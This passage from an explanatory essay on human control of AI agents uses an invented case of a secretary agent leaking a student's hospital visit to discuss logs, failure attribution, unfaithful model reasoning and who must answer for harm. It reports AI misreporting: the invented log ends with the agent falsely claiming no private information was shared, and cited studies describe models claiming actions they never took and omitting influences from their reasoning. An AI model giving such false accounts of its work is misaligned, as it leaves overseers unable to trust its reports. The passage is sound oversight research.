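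The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like recruitment and exams. A university that wants an agent to rank job applicants should therefore check which date applies before assuming the provider has supplied such instructions. The date doesn't affect the leader's ordinary letters, because handling correspondence isn't on the high-risk list.

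Two broader duties do apply to her agent. From August 2026, the 2024 text requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the thirty agents, and business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. From February 2025, the text also requires providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI for their work with it, though the Commission has proposed replacing this duty with encouragement from governments. Neither duty would have brought the three facts about Mira together.

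### One person, several people or nobody

The usual wording of the tracing condition favours a single person who understands enough, and the best argument for requiring one is that it helps prevent harm. Someone who knows about the shared memory has no reason to turn it off unless they also know that the letters contain secrets, and someone who knows only about the secrets won't ask for a change to a memory they have never heard of. Only a person who knows both facts can see the danger and feel responsible for removing it.

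One objection is that nobody understands the whole of a modern technology. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the entire experiment alone. Even a model's developers can't fully explain why it produced a particular sentence. If the tracing condition requires complete understanding, neither AI agents nor aeroplanes will ever meet it.

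But the condition can require less. The leader needn't know how anyone trained the model. It would be enough to know that the agent remembers things from one correspondent to the next and sometimes repeats them in the wrong place. She could understand this without technical training if somebody took a minute to explain it.

Hardwig concluded that either people can know things from evidence that only others have, or the knowledge belongs to the group. The second possibility suggests combining the parties' partial understandings, as the law has sometimes done. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and an American appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by making sure no employee knew enough.

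That reasoning suits a court deciding liability after the event. It is less useful for tracing, which is mainly meant to prevent harm. The bank's combined knowledge prevented nothing, because no employee had acted on it. Adding up what the developer, deployer and leader know would not protect Mira either.

The combined reading is much stronger if it requires the parties to exchange what they know. A surgeon and an anaesthetist don't have each other's training, but before an operation each can tell the other what might go wrong. The developer, deployer and user could do the same without becoming experts in each other's work. Their knowledge would also stay more up to date than one person's notes, since developers and deployers change their products often.

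The main objection is that an exchange can be a mere formality. The developer publishes a long system card, the deployer links to it in the terms, the leader clicks "accept", and each assumes that one of the others has thought about confidentiality. When an exchange works, somebody usually ends up knowing both the technical fact and the duty it puts at risk, so the single-person reading is satisfied as well. The two readings therefore differ mainly over delegations too complicated for anyone to follow even in outline, such as a chain of agents from several companies. These could still satisfy the combined reading if each party understands its own part and can halt the run.

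Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also require moral understanding from everyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design, deployment or use, which is useful on either reading. They admit that this may go further than the original condition. A well-informed person at the end of the chain doesn't excuse carelessness earlier in it. The engineer who chose a shared memory couldn't have known about Mira, but could have foreseen that people tell a secretary things in confidence.

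If nobody in the chain understands enough, the agent shouldn't run. A delegation that fails the tracing condition is not under meaningful human control, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expressly allow for the conclusion that a system is unacceptable in some contexts. Their hiring example is a good candidate. A program trained on the performance reviews of current staff scores job applicants' video interviews, partly on facial expressions. The employer believes that the program will reduce discrimination. It sets the pass mark and has final authority over the process, but it can't assess the process because it gets no explanation of the scores.

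One can object that refusing has costs too. Without the agent, the leader might leave Mira's letter unanswered for two weeks. If a university forbids every agent that nobody fully understands, its staff might use them privately, with no agenda and no agreement with the deployer. A strict standard would probably also rule out some human assistants, since few managers could say in advance what a new secretary will accidentally reveal.

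The objection is much weaker because a delegated task can be narrowed. If nobody understands the agent well enough to let it send letters, somebody may still understand it well enough to let it sort them. For most delegations, it is best to require one named person with enough of both kinds of understanding, to expect the other parties to give that person the information they need, and to narrow the task until that person's understanding covers it. If no task worth delegating remains, the agent shouldn't run.

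### Questions for the named person

The person should answer these questions before the run starts. For the secretary agent, the obvious candidate is the leader, with help from the deployer and the university's technical staff.

| Question | If she can't answer |
|---|---|
| What will the agent do with these five letters? | She doesn't yet understand it well enough to let it send anything. It can write drafts while she learns. |
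| What is the worst it could do with its present access, and to whom? | Remove access until she can say. |
| Which known failures matter here, given this agent's tools and memory? | Ask the deployer. If it can't or won't say, keep back any work in which a mistake would be hard to repair. |
| Whose instructions outrank hers, and what do they contain? | Don't use the agent where it would matter that hers prevailed. |
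| What does she owe the people affected that an outsider might overlook? | She may know the software but not the work. Find someone who knows the work. |
| Can she stop this agent quickly, and how would she know that she should? | No unattended runs. |
| Does she accept that she has to answer for using it here? | Name someone who does, or don't start. |

The first question guards against misplaced confidence, like that of the commanders who accepted responsibility for a weapon they overestimated. The leader writes down what she expects the agent to do with five letters, including a couple of awkward ones, and then runs the agent on them in a copy of her mailbox. Five letters won't reveal a rare failure, but if she predicts three of them wrongly, her other answers deserve less trust.

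The question about stopping may be harder to answer than it looks. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once.

How good the answers need to be depends on the stakes. The retired man selling his sofa knows that the worst outcome is a bad price or £900 spent on the wrong holiday, so he can live with not knowing much about the model. Kuilman and colleagues also think that users are more likely to take the blame in such cases, because they took part willingly and the consequences are small. A hospital that wants an agent to write to patients should expect much better answers, and should probably have someone other than the vendor judge them.

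When someone can't answer a question about the agent, the problem is often easy to fix. If the leader asks the deployer about the agent's memory, she may learn from one reply that it covers all her correspondents. If the deployer can keep each correspondent's memory separate, she can ask for that before Mira writes. If not, she can give her students another address, which the agent can't access, for anything about their health.

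## Using action logs to reconstruct what happened

Suppose nobody asks about the shared memory in time, and the seminar's organiser learns that Mira has a hospital appointment. Mira complains, and the leader has to find out how the organiser learned of it. The leader's best source is the action log, which records the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and messages. A human secretary could only try to remember the week, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that designers can make an agent record its activities automatically and in detail.

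### What a useful log contains

A useful log lets someone who wasn't there trace a harmful action back to the instruction behind it, and then to the people who set the agent up. It needs to record the delegator's instruction, the version of the agenda in force, the agent and model with their versions, and the permissions the agent had at the time. It also needs to include every tool call with its result, the exact words of every hand-off to another agent, and every approval and who or what gave it.

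Many logs record an agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined 184 failures recorded this way and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably tell what had gone wrong. If the leader has only the letter to the organiser, she can't tell whether the agent volunteered the reason for Mira's absence or was told to give one.

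### Reading a log backwards

An invented log of the leak might look like this:

| Line | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00 | Run starts for the leader. Secretary agent 3.4, with version 6 of her agenda and version 12 of the deployer's standing instructions. It may read and send mail, edit the diary and use sub-agents. |
| 2 | Mon 09:12 | Reads Mira's message: she will miss Thursday's seminar because of a hospital appointment. |
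| 3 | Mon 09:12 | Saves to memory: "Mira away Thursday, hospital." Source: line 2. Available for: all correspondents. |
| 4 | Wed 14:03 | Reads the organiser's message: "Is Mira coming on Thursday?" |
| 5 | Wed 14:03 | Hands the reply to a drafting sub-agent, with the memory entry from line 3 and the instruction "Answer the organiser and give a helpful reason for any absence." |
| 6 | Wed 14:04 | Sub-agent returns a draft that mentions the hospital. Stated reason: "The organiser needs this to plan the session." |
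| 7 | Wed 14:04 | The deployer's automated privacy check approves the draft. No person sees it. |
| 8 | Wed 14:04 | Sends the letter to the organiser. Mail server confirms delivery. |
| 9 | Wed 18:00 | Reports to the leader: "Seminar query answered. No private information shared." |

The leader starts at line 8, where the harm occurred. She and colleagues check a tool call by asking whether the tool suits the task, whether each value comes from the request or from something the agent has read, and whether the request allows only one interpretation. They designed these questions to prevent bad actions, but the questions are just as useful afterwards. Sending a letter was a suitable way to answer the organiser. The hospital detail in the line 6 draft can be traced to the memory entry in line 3 and Mira's own message in line 2. The interpretation was the problem, because the organiser had asked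 only whether Mira was coming and "no" would have been enough.

The sub-agent wrote more than that because, as line 5 shows, the secretary agent had told it to give a reason for any absence. The leader never wrote such a rule. It may come from the deployer's standing instructions, but line 1 records only their version number, so she has to ask the deployer for the text. Line 7 shows that software approved the letter, but not what the software checked for. Line 8 contradicts the report in line 9.

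The log can be used to identify the people involved only with the help of other records. The leader wrote version 6 of the agenda, which protects unpublished research but doesn't mention students' health. Somebody at the deployer chose to use a single memory for all correspondents, and somebody there set up the privacy check. The developer's staff knew that the model sometimes repeats details where they don't belong. She can now ask each of them what they knew on Monday morning.

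### From a proposal in 2024 to practice in 2026

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and consider three ways to get it. Agent identifiers show other parties whether they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs keep a record for later. In Mira's case, an identifier would have shown the organiser that an agent wrote the letter, monitoring might have stopped the letter, and the log lets the leader reconstruct the leak.

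Chan and colleagues also noted that the deployer can generally see everything an agent produces, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach it. The university's mail server, for example, could record the agent reading and sending mail in lines 2, 4 and 8, but not the memory entry, the hand-off, the draft or the privacy check. The deployer could also store everything the agent reads, but may choose not to in order to protect users' privacy. When people run agents without a deployer, the company that supplies the computers may be the only one able to help. Chan and colleagues called for more study rather than immediate adoption because such records could put privacy at risk and give their holders power.

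*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reviews 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do. It sorts the connections in a record by where they come from. The software around the agent can log that a tool call happened and what it returned. A person or a model has to infer that one step depended on another. Connections that the agent itself declares, for example by citing a source or giving a reason, are the weakest kind.

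Software can record the events in lines 2 to 5 of the invented log. The link between the memory entry and the leak is an inference, and the reason in line 6 and the assurance in line 9 are only declarations. More detailed logging wouldn't change this. The survey therefore recommends that developers of auditable agents log each step, then spend the remaining budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who can judge whether the evidence supported an action.

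The survey found that few systems keep detailed records that can be used for several purposes, such as debugging, audit and recovery. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the whole path from evidence and memory to a final action and its repair. The selection was not exhaustive, and nobody outside the team checked the ratings, so there may be exceptions.

It also found little reporting of protection against tampering. This matters to the leader because the deployer holds the log and may be partly at fault. One common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If *e_i* is entry *i* and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code, the fingerprint is *h_i* = *H*(*h_i*₋₁, *e_i*). Changing line 3 would change every fingerprint from there on, so the leader could detect the edit if she had kept a copy of the last fingerprint,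 although she still couldn't detect an event that the deployer never recorded.

### Finding the agent and the step

Researchers have tested how well language models can use the log of a failed run to identify which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive mistake occurred. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, built from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure.

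The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%, but no single method achieved both. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, while reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step. On average, reading the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing.

Later work has improved on this. *FALAT* (2026) traces the dependencies between steps, and Chen and colleagues use fuller logs in their benchmark, TraceElephant. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures from much longer runs, which average 156 steps.

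| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, *FALAT*, automatically built systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, *FALAT*, hand-built system | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| TraceElephant, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, without inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The TraceElephant figures come from tests in which the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with full logs fell to 59.1% in identifying the agent and 26.1% in identifying the step. The leader's situation is closer to the tests with the answer, since she knows what the letter should have left out.

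Finding the exact step at fault is still hard in long runs. With the same model, five methods found it in 30–36% of the Who&When failures but in only 3–13% of those in LongRCA Bench, whose runs are longer. The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole gap. The 51.1% score for identifying the responsible role is only 10.8 percentage points higher than the 40.3% that would result from always blaming the role most often at fault in each kind of task.

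People also find this task hard. When two LongRCA Bench annotators labelled the same failure, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than twenty steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before anyone scored the models.

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers define the decisive mistake differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In Mira's case that is probably line 3, where the agent saved a health matter to a memory it uses for everyone. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, and if a later check was meant to catch the mistake, they blame the check. The decisive step is then line 7. Neither answer is wrong, and the deployer should probably fix both steps. *Rethinking Failure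 Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for such differences by scoring a ranking of suspect steps instead of a single answer.

A high score doesn't always mean that a model can diagnose failures. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a run that had been going well. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of its systems the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these examples scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A company that buys such a model to investigate its agents should test it on real failures of its own.

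### Replaying the run

Even a careful reader of a finished log can mistake an event that accompanied a failure for its cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an earlier event should restore the run to a saved point, change only that event in what the agent sees, and let the agent continue. This applies the counterfactual test for tracking to a run that has already gone wrong.

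The leader could ask the deployer to restart a copy of the agent at line 5, with sending disabled and the instruction to give a reason removed. If the drafts still mention the hospital about as often, the instruction wasn't the cause. She needs several runs with and without the instruction, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In TraceElephant, being able to rerun the system raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the faulty agent by less than a percentage point, so the task remains hard even with replay.

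Investigators can also easily restore a run imperfectly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run. The copies behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher rate. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only copies would have hidden the problem. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The test did not involve a language model. An exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on somebody else's servers, in which case investigators have to compare how often each outcome occurs.

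### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An investigator can't rely solely on the agent's explanation for mentioning the hospital, though asking for one would be quicker. Line 6 gives a reason, but the model wrote it as part of its output, and something else may have produced the draft. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but an investigator can't tell from the reasoning alone whether it is complete.

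If the leader confronts the agent on Friday, any apology it gives is new text, generated from her question and whatever remains of Wednesday's run. If the harness has since summarised that run, the agent may have little more to go on than she does.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model typically apologised and called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of the word into the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model's account did depend on its internal activity, so it may be useful as a lead. But the model had not chosen the word in either case, and Lindsey could change its answer from an apology to a justification by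 altering that activity.

Models may also be poor critics of their own work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which a wrong claim appeared either as the model's own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Changing only the label, from the model's own thought to another source, raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. It therefore seems better to give the log to a separate model, without presenting it as that model's own work.

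The most misleading account an agent can give is a false report that the work went well. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research group Transluce found that a version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it could not have taken, such as running code on a laptop when it had no tool for running code. Agents in Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial also reported unfinished work as done. Line 9 contains the same kind of error, which the leader can catch by comparing the line with the letter. A log should therefore store the mail server's confirmation separately from the agent's statement that it sent something.

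### The burden of reading and the cost to privacy

The invented log has nine lines, but a real one can be as long as several books. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected records of 50 failures. The median record was 286,000 tokens long, which would take a person roughly fourteen hours to read as ordinary prose. They note that in one security incident, investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files and found previously missed evidence on each new pass.

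Models tend to give a plausible cause before reading all the evidence. When Claude Opus 4.8 examined the 50 failures, it scored 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but repeatedly asking it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read raised the score to 0.608. GPT-5.5 improved equally with either request. On short logs there was little left to find, and further questions often led the models to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The leader can use a model to find the lines worth reading, but she should read them herself.

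She also has to consider Mira's privacy. Mira's appointment now appears in lines 2 and 3 and in the stored text of the draft and the letter, so anyone with access to the log can learn what the organiser should never have been told. The deployer could leave out message contents, but investigators would lose the inputs that help them most. A reasonable compromise is to store a reference to each message in the log and keep the message itself in the mailbox, where the leader already controls access. The log then becomes less useful if someone deletes the message. The agent's memory entries and hand-offs would still need separate protection, because they exist nowhere else.

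The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, set a different requirement. The Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including these duties.

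The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't expressly require a recruitment agent's log to include the wording of hand-offs, though a chain of agents would be hard to monitor without it. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires people and judges their performance, whose bias might become visible only after years. The university can keep the logs for longer if it has a good reason, but then it also keeps more personal information about every applicant.

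None of this applies to the leader's ordinary correspondence. If she wants a log, she has to ask for one when she chooses the product.

### What a log cannot supply

Even if a complete log, honest answers from everyone involved and a successful replay give the leader a full understanding of the leak, the tracing condition is still not met, because nobody understood both the agent and their own responsibility for it while they could still act on that understanding.

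A log can show what someone understood before an incident, but it can't create that understanding afterward. Similarly, if a driver crashes because someone spiked his drink, a blood test can explain the crash, but it doesn't mean he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If the deployer's records include an engineer's warning from last month that shared memory could expose secrets, the leak may trace to whoever read the warning and ignored it. The log shows when that person opened the message, but not whether they understood it.

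Baum and colleagues would reply that this focuses too narrowly on a single run. Each inspection informs the next agenda, so the delegator's understanding grows. People learn most jobs this way, and nobody expects a new manager to foresee every mistake an assistant might make. Inspection can also happen before the harm. The entry in line 3 was in the log from Monday morning, and if the leader had checked the agent's memory that evening, she would have had two days to remove it.

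The reply is convincing for frequent mistakes that she can repair, as long as the agent stays the same. It is weaker when the deployer replaces the model or adds a tool, because some of what she has learned may no longer hold, though she can at least see from the version numbers in the log when the agent has changed. She also has to know what to look for. A reader who had never thought about students' health might have taken line 3 for an ordinary note.

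Above all, the reply can't justify the first run. If a delegator can understand an agent only by inspecting what it has done, somebody has to bear the risk while the delegator learns, and here it was Mira. The leader could have learned much of the same by testing the agent on a copy of her mailbox, or by having it only write drafts for a month. Repeated inspection is therefore a good reason to begin with work in which mistakes do little harm, and to extend the agent's authority as the delegator comes to understand it.

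Reading the log also changes her responsibility. Before Wednesday, she didn't know that the agent could pass one correspondent's secret to another. If she reads the log but restarts the agent on Monday without changing its memory, the next leak will trace to her.

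## Deciding who must answer for the outcome

The leader now knows how the organiser heard about Mira's appointment. She still has to work out what she owes Mira, and what the deployer and the developer owe them both.

A person can control a system and still fail in a duty, so knowing how much control each person had doesn't settle who must answer for the outcome. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) imagines a smart thermostat that keeps an office at whatever temperature feels right to the thermostat's owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although a visiting colleague has a condition that makes the cold dangerous. Wood holds that the thermostat is still under the owner's meaningful control, but the owner has failed the colleague by forgetting to change the settings. Conversely, someone who had little control over a system may still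 owe an explanation for what it did.

### Four responsibility gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what the machine does. Responsibility requires knowledge and control, and because these machines change their behaviour with experience, people know less about them and have less control over them. Society can therefore either use the machines and accept the gap, or give them up and keep human responsibility.

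Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the responsibility gap is at least four separate problems, and that they can arise without machine learning. It has long been hard to find a culprit in large bureaucracies because so many people contribute to each decision. AI adds more people to the chain, along with software that is hard to explain.

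| Gap | What is missing | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Three facts together cause the leak about Mira, and each party knew only one of them. |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A student asks the leader why she refused to see him, and she has no idea. |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | A council uses an outside company's agent to sort housing applications, and no official can tell an applicant why she lost her place. |
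| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | The engineer who chose a shared memory thought only about convenience. |

Closing one responsibility gap may leave the others open. A good log might let the leader explain the refusal to the student, but it wouldn't make anyone blameworthy for it. The tracing condition mostly addresses active responsibility, since it requires somebody who understands the danger and accepts the duty to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think culpability matters too, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated and may turn their anger on a scapegoat.

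Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that people can properly regard even sophisticated AI systems the way they regard a car that breaks down, which it makes no sense to resent. It concludes that these systems don't undermine the ways we hold people responsible. If that is right, Mira shouldn't blame the agent, but she still needs to know which people must answer for the outcome.

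### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener separates answerability from blame. People are answerable if others can legitimately ask them to explain and justify what happened, even if they turn out to have done nothing wrong.

Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child even though he was careful and could not have foreseen the accident. Drivers have a duty to guard against collisions, so the child's parents may ask him to account for his part in it. It may be enough for him to answer briefly that he did his best and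 that the failure was beyond his control.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't manage it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. For the lorry driver, the next best thing includes answering the parents. A driver who dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would show them disrespect and add to the harm.

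Ordinary kindness, which everyone at the scene owes the parents, doesn't seem to explain this fully. A witness could give an accurate report and go home, but the driver would need to do more. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of such cases, but accepts that the argument isn't conclusive.

Baum and colleagues apply the idea to people who delegate to agents. Suppose the leader had written a careful agenda that protected students' health, tested the agent and read its logs, and the agent still exposed Mira's secret in a way no test had revealed. On their view, the leader would owe Mira an answer, because protecting her students' confidences was her job and the agenda was her precaution against failing to protect them.

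The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. On his view, people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and an act does so only if they had a chance, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody can respond to a danger they couldn't have foreseen. The leader has nothing to answer for if she looks back over her decisions and finds nothing she should have done differently.

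Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but distinguishes two kinds. One is the chance to notice a reason at the moment of acting, which the leader lacked on Wednesday afternoon. The other is the earlier chance to take precautions against a type of harm. Taking precautions is a response to the reasons against the harm, so she had this second kind of opportunity when she wrote the agenda, even though she couldn't foresee this particular leak.

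The reply depends on how broadly one describes the type of harm. The leader could take precautions against leaks of students' secrets, but hardly against "a leak through a memory shared by all correspondents" if she had never heard of such a memory. Shoemaker's objection applies again if the description is that narrow, while a very broad description makes almost anyone answerable for almost anything. Her role suggests a sensible description in between, because a supervisor has a duty to protect what students tell her in confidence, however it might get out.

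Kiener's condition also applies to people without a professional role, whom Baum and colleagues' account does not easily cover. The retired man has a duty not to mislead whoever buys his sofa. If his agent tells the buyer that the sofa is fireproof, he has to answer for that, even though selling furniture isn't his job.

### Matching the failure to the person who answers

Baum and colleagues judge a delegator's conduct by what her role required her to guard against, not by whether she foresaw or controlled a particular letter. She deliberately gave up control over individual letters when she delegated dozens of them an hour. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure by where the link between her reasons and the agent's behaviour broke.

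| What happened | Type of failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda was sound, and harm occurred anyway | None | The agent politely declines to say why Mira is away, and the organiser guesses that she is ill. | The leader, without blame |
| The agenda was careless | Specification | The leader lets the agent answer questions about the group's work and forgets to mention unpublished results. | The leader, who may also be to blame |
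| Nobody read the results properly | Inspection | A weekly report shows that students are losing out, and the leader doesn't open it. | The leader, who may also be to blame |
| The system didn't pass the agenda on in a usable form | Translation | The leader bans sending manuscripts on Wednesday, but the software goes on using Tuesday's agenda. | The provider |
| The agent had the agenda and didn't follow it | Compliance | The ban is in the text the model receives, and the agent sends a manuscript anyway. | The provider |

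"Provider" is used here as the EU AI Act defines it. The company that sells the secretary agent may in turn have a complaint against the model's developer. The provider can also be responsible for an inspection failure if the log is unreadable or leaves out what the leader would need to see.

Once the leader knows that she has to answer, she can do so in several ways. She can offer a justification, denying that she did anything wrong. For example, she might show that the agent was right to refuse some students because the others had exams that week. She can offer an excuse, admitting a fault but giving a reason not to blame her, such as ignorance she couldn't reasonably have avoided. She could also deny that the agent caused the harm, if the organiser had heard about the hospital from Mira's flatmate, or argue that her role didn't require her to prevent it. If none of these answers is true,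 she should acknowledge the failure and apologise. Mira is entitled to some reply even if the log is incomplete and nobody can reconstruct why the agent wrote what it did.

In the actual leak, the leader left students' health off her agenda, which is a specification failure. She has a good excuse for not knowing about the shared memory, but a weaker one for forgetting that students tell their supervisor private things, because that has nothing to do with software.

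The deployer's responsibility is harder to decide. Its shared memory and standing instructions didn't cause the agent to depart from the leader's agenda, because the agenda didn't cover the matter. The four types measure every failure against the delegator's agenda, so they can miss a dangerous default that she never thought to rule out. But Baum and colleagues say that providers have their own obligations, including one to supply a system that someone can oversee. The deployer should have to answer under that obligation. Otherwise, the less a delegator knows about a product, the more of its faults would count as gaps in her agenda.

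Luck also affects who has to answer. Another professor might use the same product with the same agenda and have no leak, because none of her students has written about a hospital. She would be no more careful than the leader, but she would have no harm to answer for. Baum and colleagues accept this as part of occupying a role and insist only that bad luck shouldn't count as fault. The leak therefore doesn't by itself prove that the leader's agenda was careless.

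### Answering for a system one didn't understand

Strict answerability is in tension with the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands what the agent can do. Strict answerability requires only that a person caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it, so a user can be answerable even if they understood very little about the agent.

Baum and colleagues present their account of responsibility as a version of tracing for AI agents. If answerability alone were enough, the tracing condition would be far too easy to meet, since every delegator with a duty would meet it, however ignorant she was. They avoid this by requiring real oversight, including inspection and revision, and by holding that she should postpone deployment if the system doesn't allow such oversight. This makes understanding the system a duty she has before the run. It seems clearer to separate tracing, which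 helps decide whether the agent may run, from answerability, which helps decide who owes an explanation if it has run and done harm. The leader can owe Mira an explanation even if the agent was never under meaningful human control, and part of that explanation may be that the leader shouldn't have used it.

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a nearby human who takes the blame for a system's failure. Elish's 2019 paper on the idea discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. An account on which the delegator always has to answer for the outcome, however little she could see, might seem to endorse such unfair blame as a general rule.

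Kiener answers, as Baum and colleagues do, that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to divide up. In one of his examples, an engineer, Carol, programs a self-driving car to speed up on clear roads, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash, and it can't be split into her part and his, so each is answerable for the whole of it.

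Their degrees of responsibility may still differ, though these are hard to measure. In a different crash, Carol's software and Dan's settings might each have been enough alone. If causing something means supplying the energy behind it, Carol and Dan are more responsible for that crash than for the foggy one. If it means making a difference to whether something happens, they are less responsible, because removing just one contribution would not have prevented the crash. Kiener leaves this open because it doesn't affect who is answerable, only how strong each person's duty to answer is and perhaps whom the victim should approach first.

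The leak about Mira resembles the crash in the fog because the leader, the deployer and the developer all contributed to it. Each of them owes Mira an answer, and none can avoid giving one by blaming the others.

In theory this meets Elish's worry, since the leader must explain what happened but isn't to blame for what the others did. In practice, Mira can ask the leader, but she doesn't know who the deployer's engineers are and has no contract with their company. If only the leader answers, most people will conclude that the leader was at fault. The deployer therefore needs an enforceable duty to explain. For example, its contract with the university could require it to explain a harmful run within ten days. The leader can then give Mira a full explanation, including the deployer's part.

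When several people together could have prevented a harm, each may say that another is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, propose looking for whoever is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. In their example, a conference receives a paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If not, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the missing review.

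Jiang and Naumov also prove a more general result using a strict definition, on which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Suppose two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and B sees what A has done. If A dumps its pollutant, the fish die. Neither factory is responsible for their deaths, because A couldn't have stopped B from dumping its own pollutant, and B couldn't have saved the fish after A had dumped. But A could have guaranteed that there was no responsibility gap by holding back, because B alone would then have decided whether the fish lived. The general result is that if *n* parties each act once, in order, somebody is always responsible at one of the first *n* levels. The first level concerns the outcome, and each later level concerns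 the gap at the level before.

This is a useful way to think about a university that lets its staff use agents without naming anyone to oversee them. The university may have had no way to prevent this leak, but it could easily have put someone in charge. But the definition does not account for what people knew. Under it, a party would be responsible for not taking a step that would have worked, even if that party had no reason to think of it.

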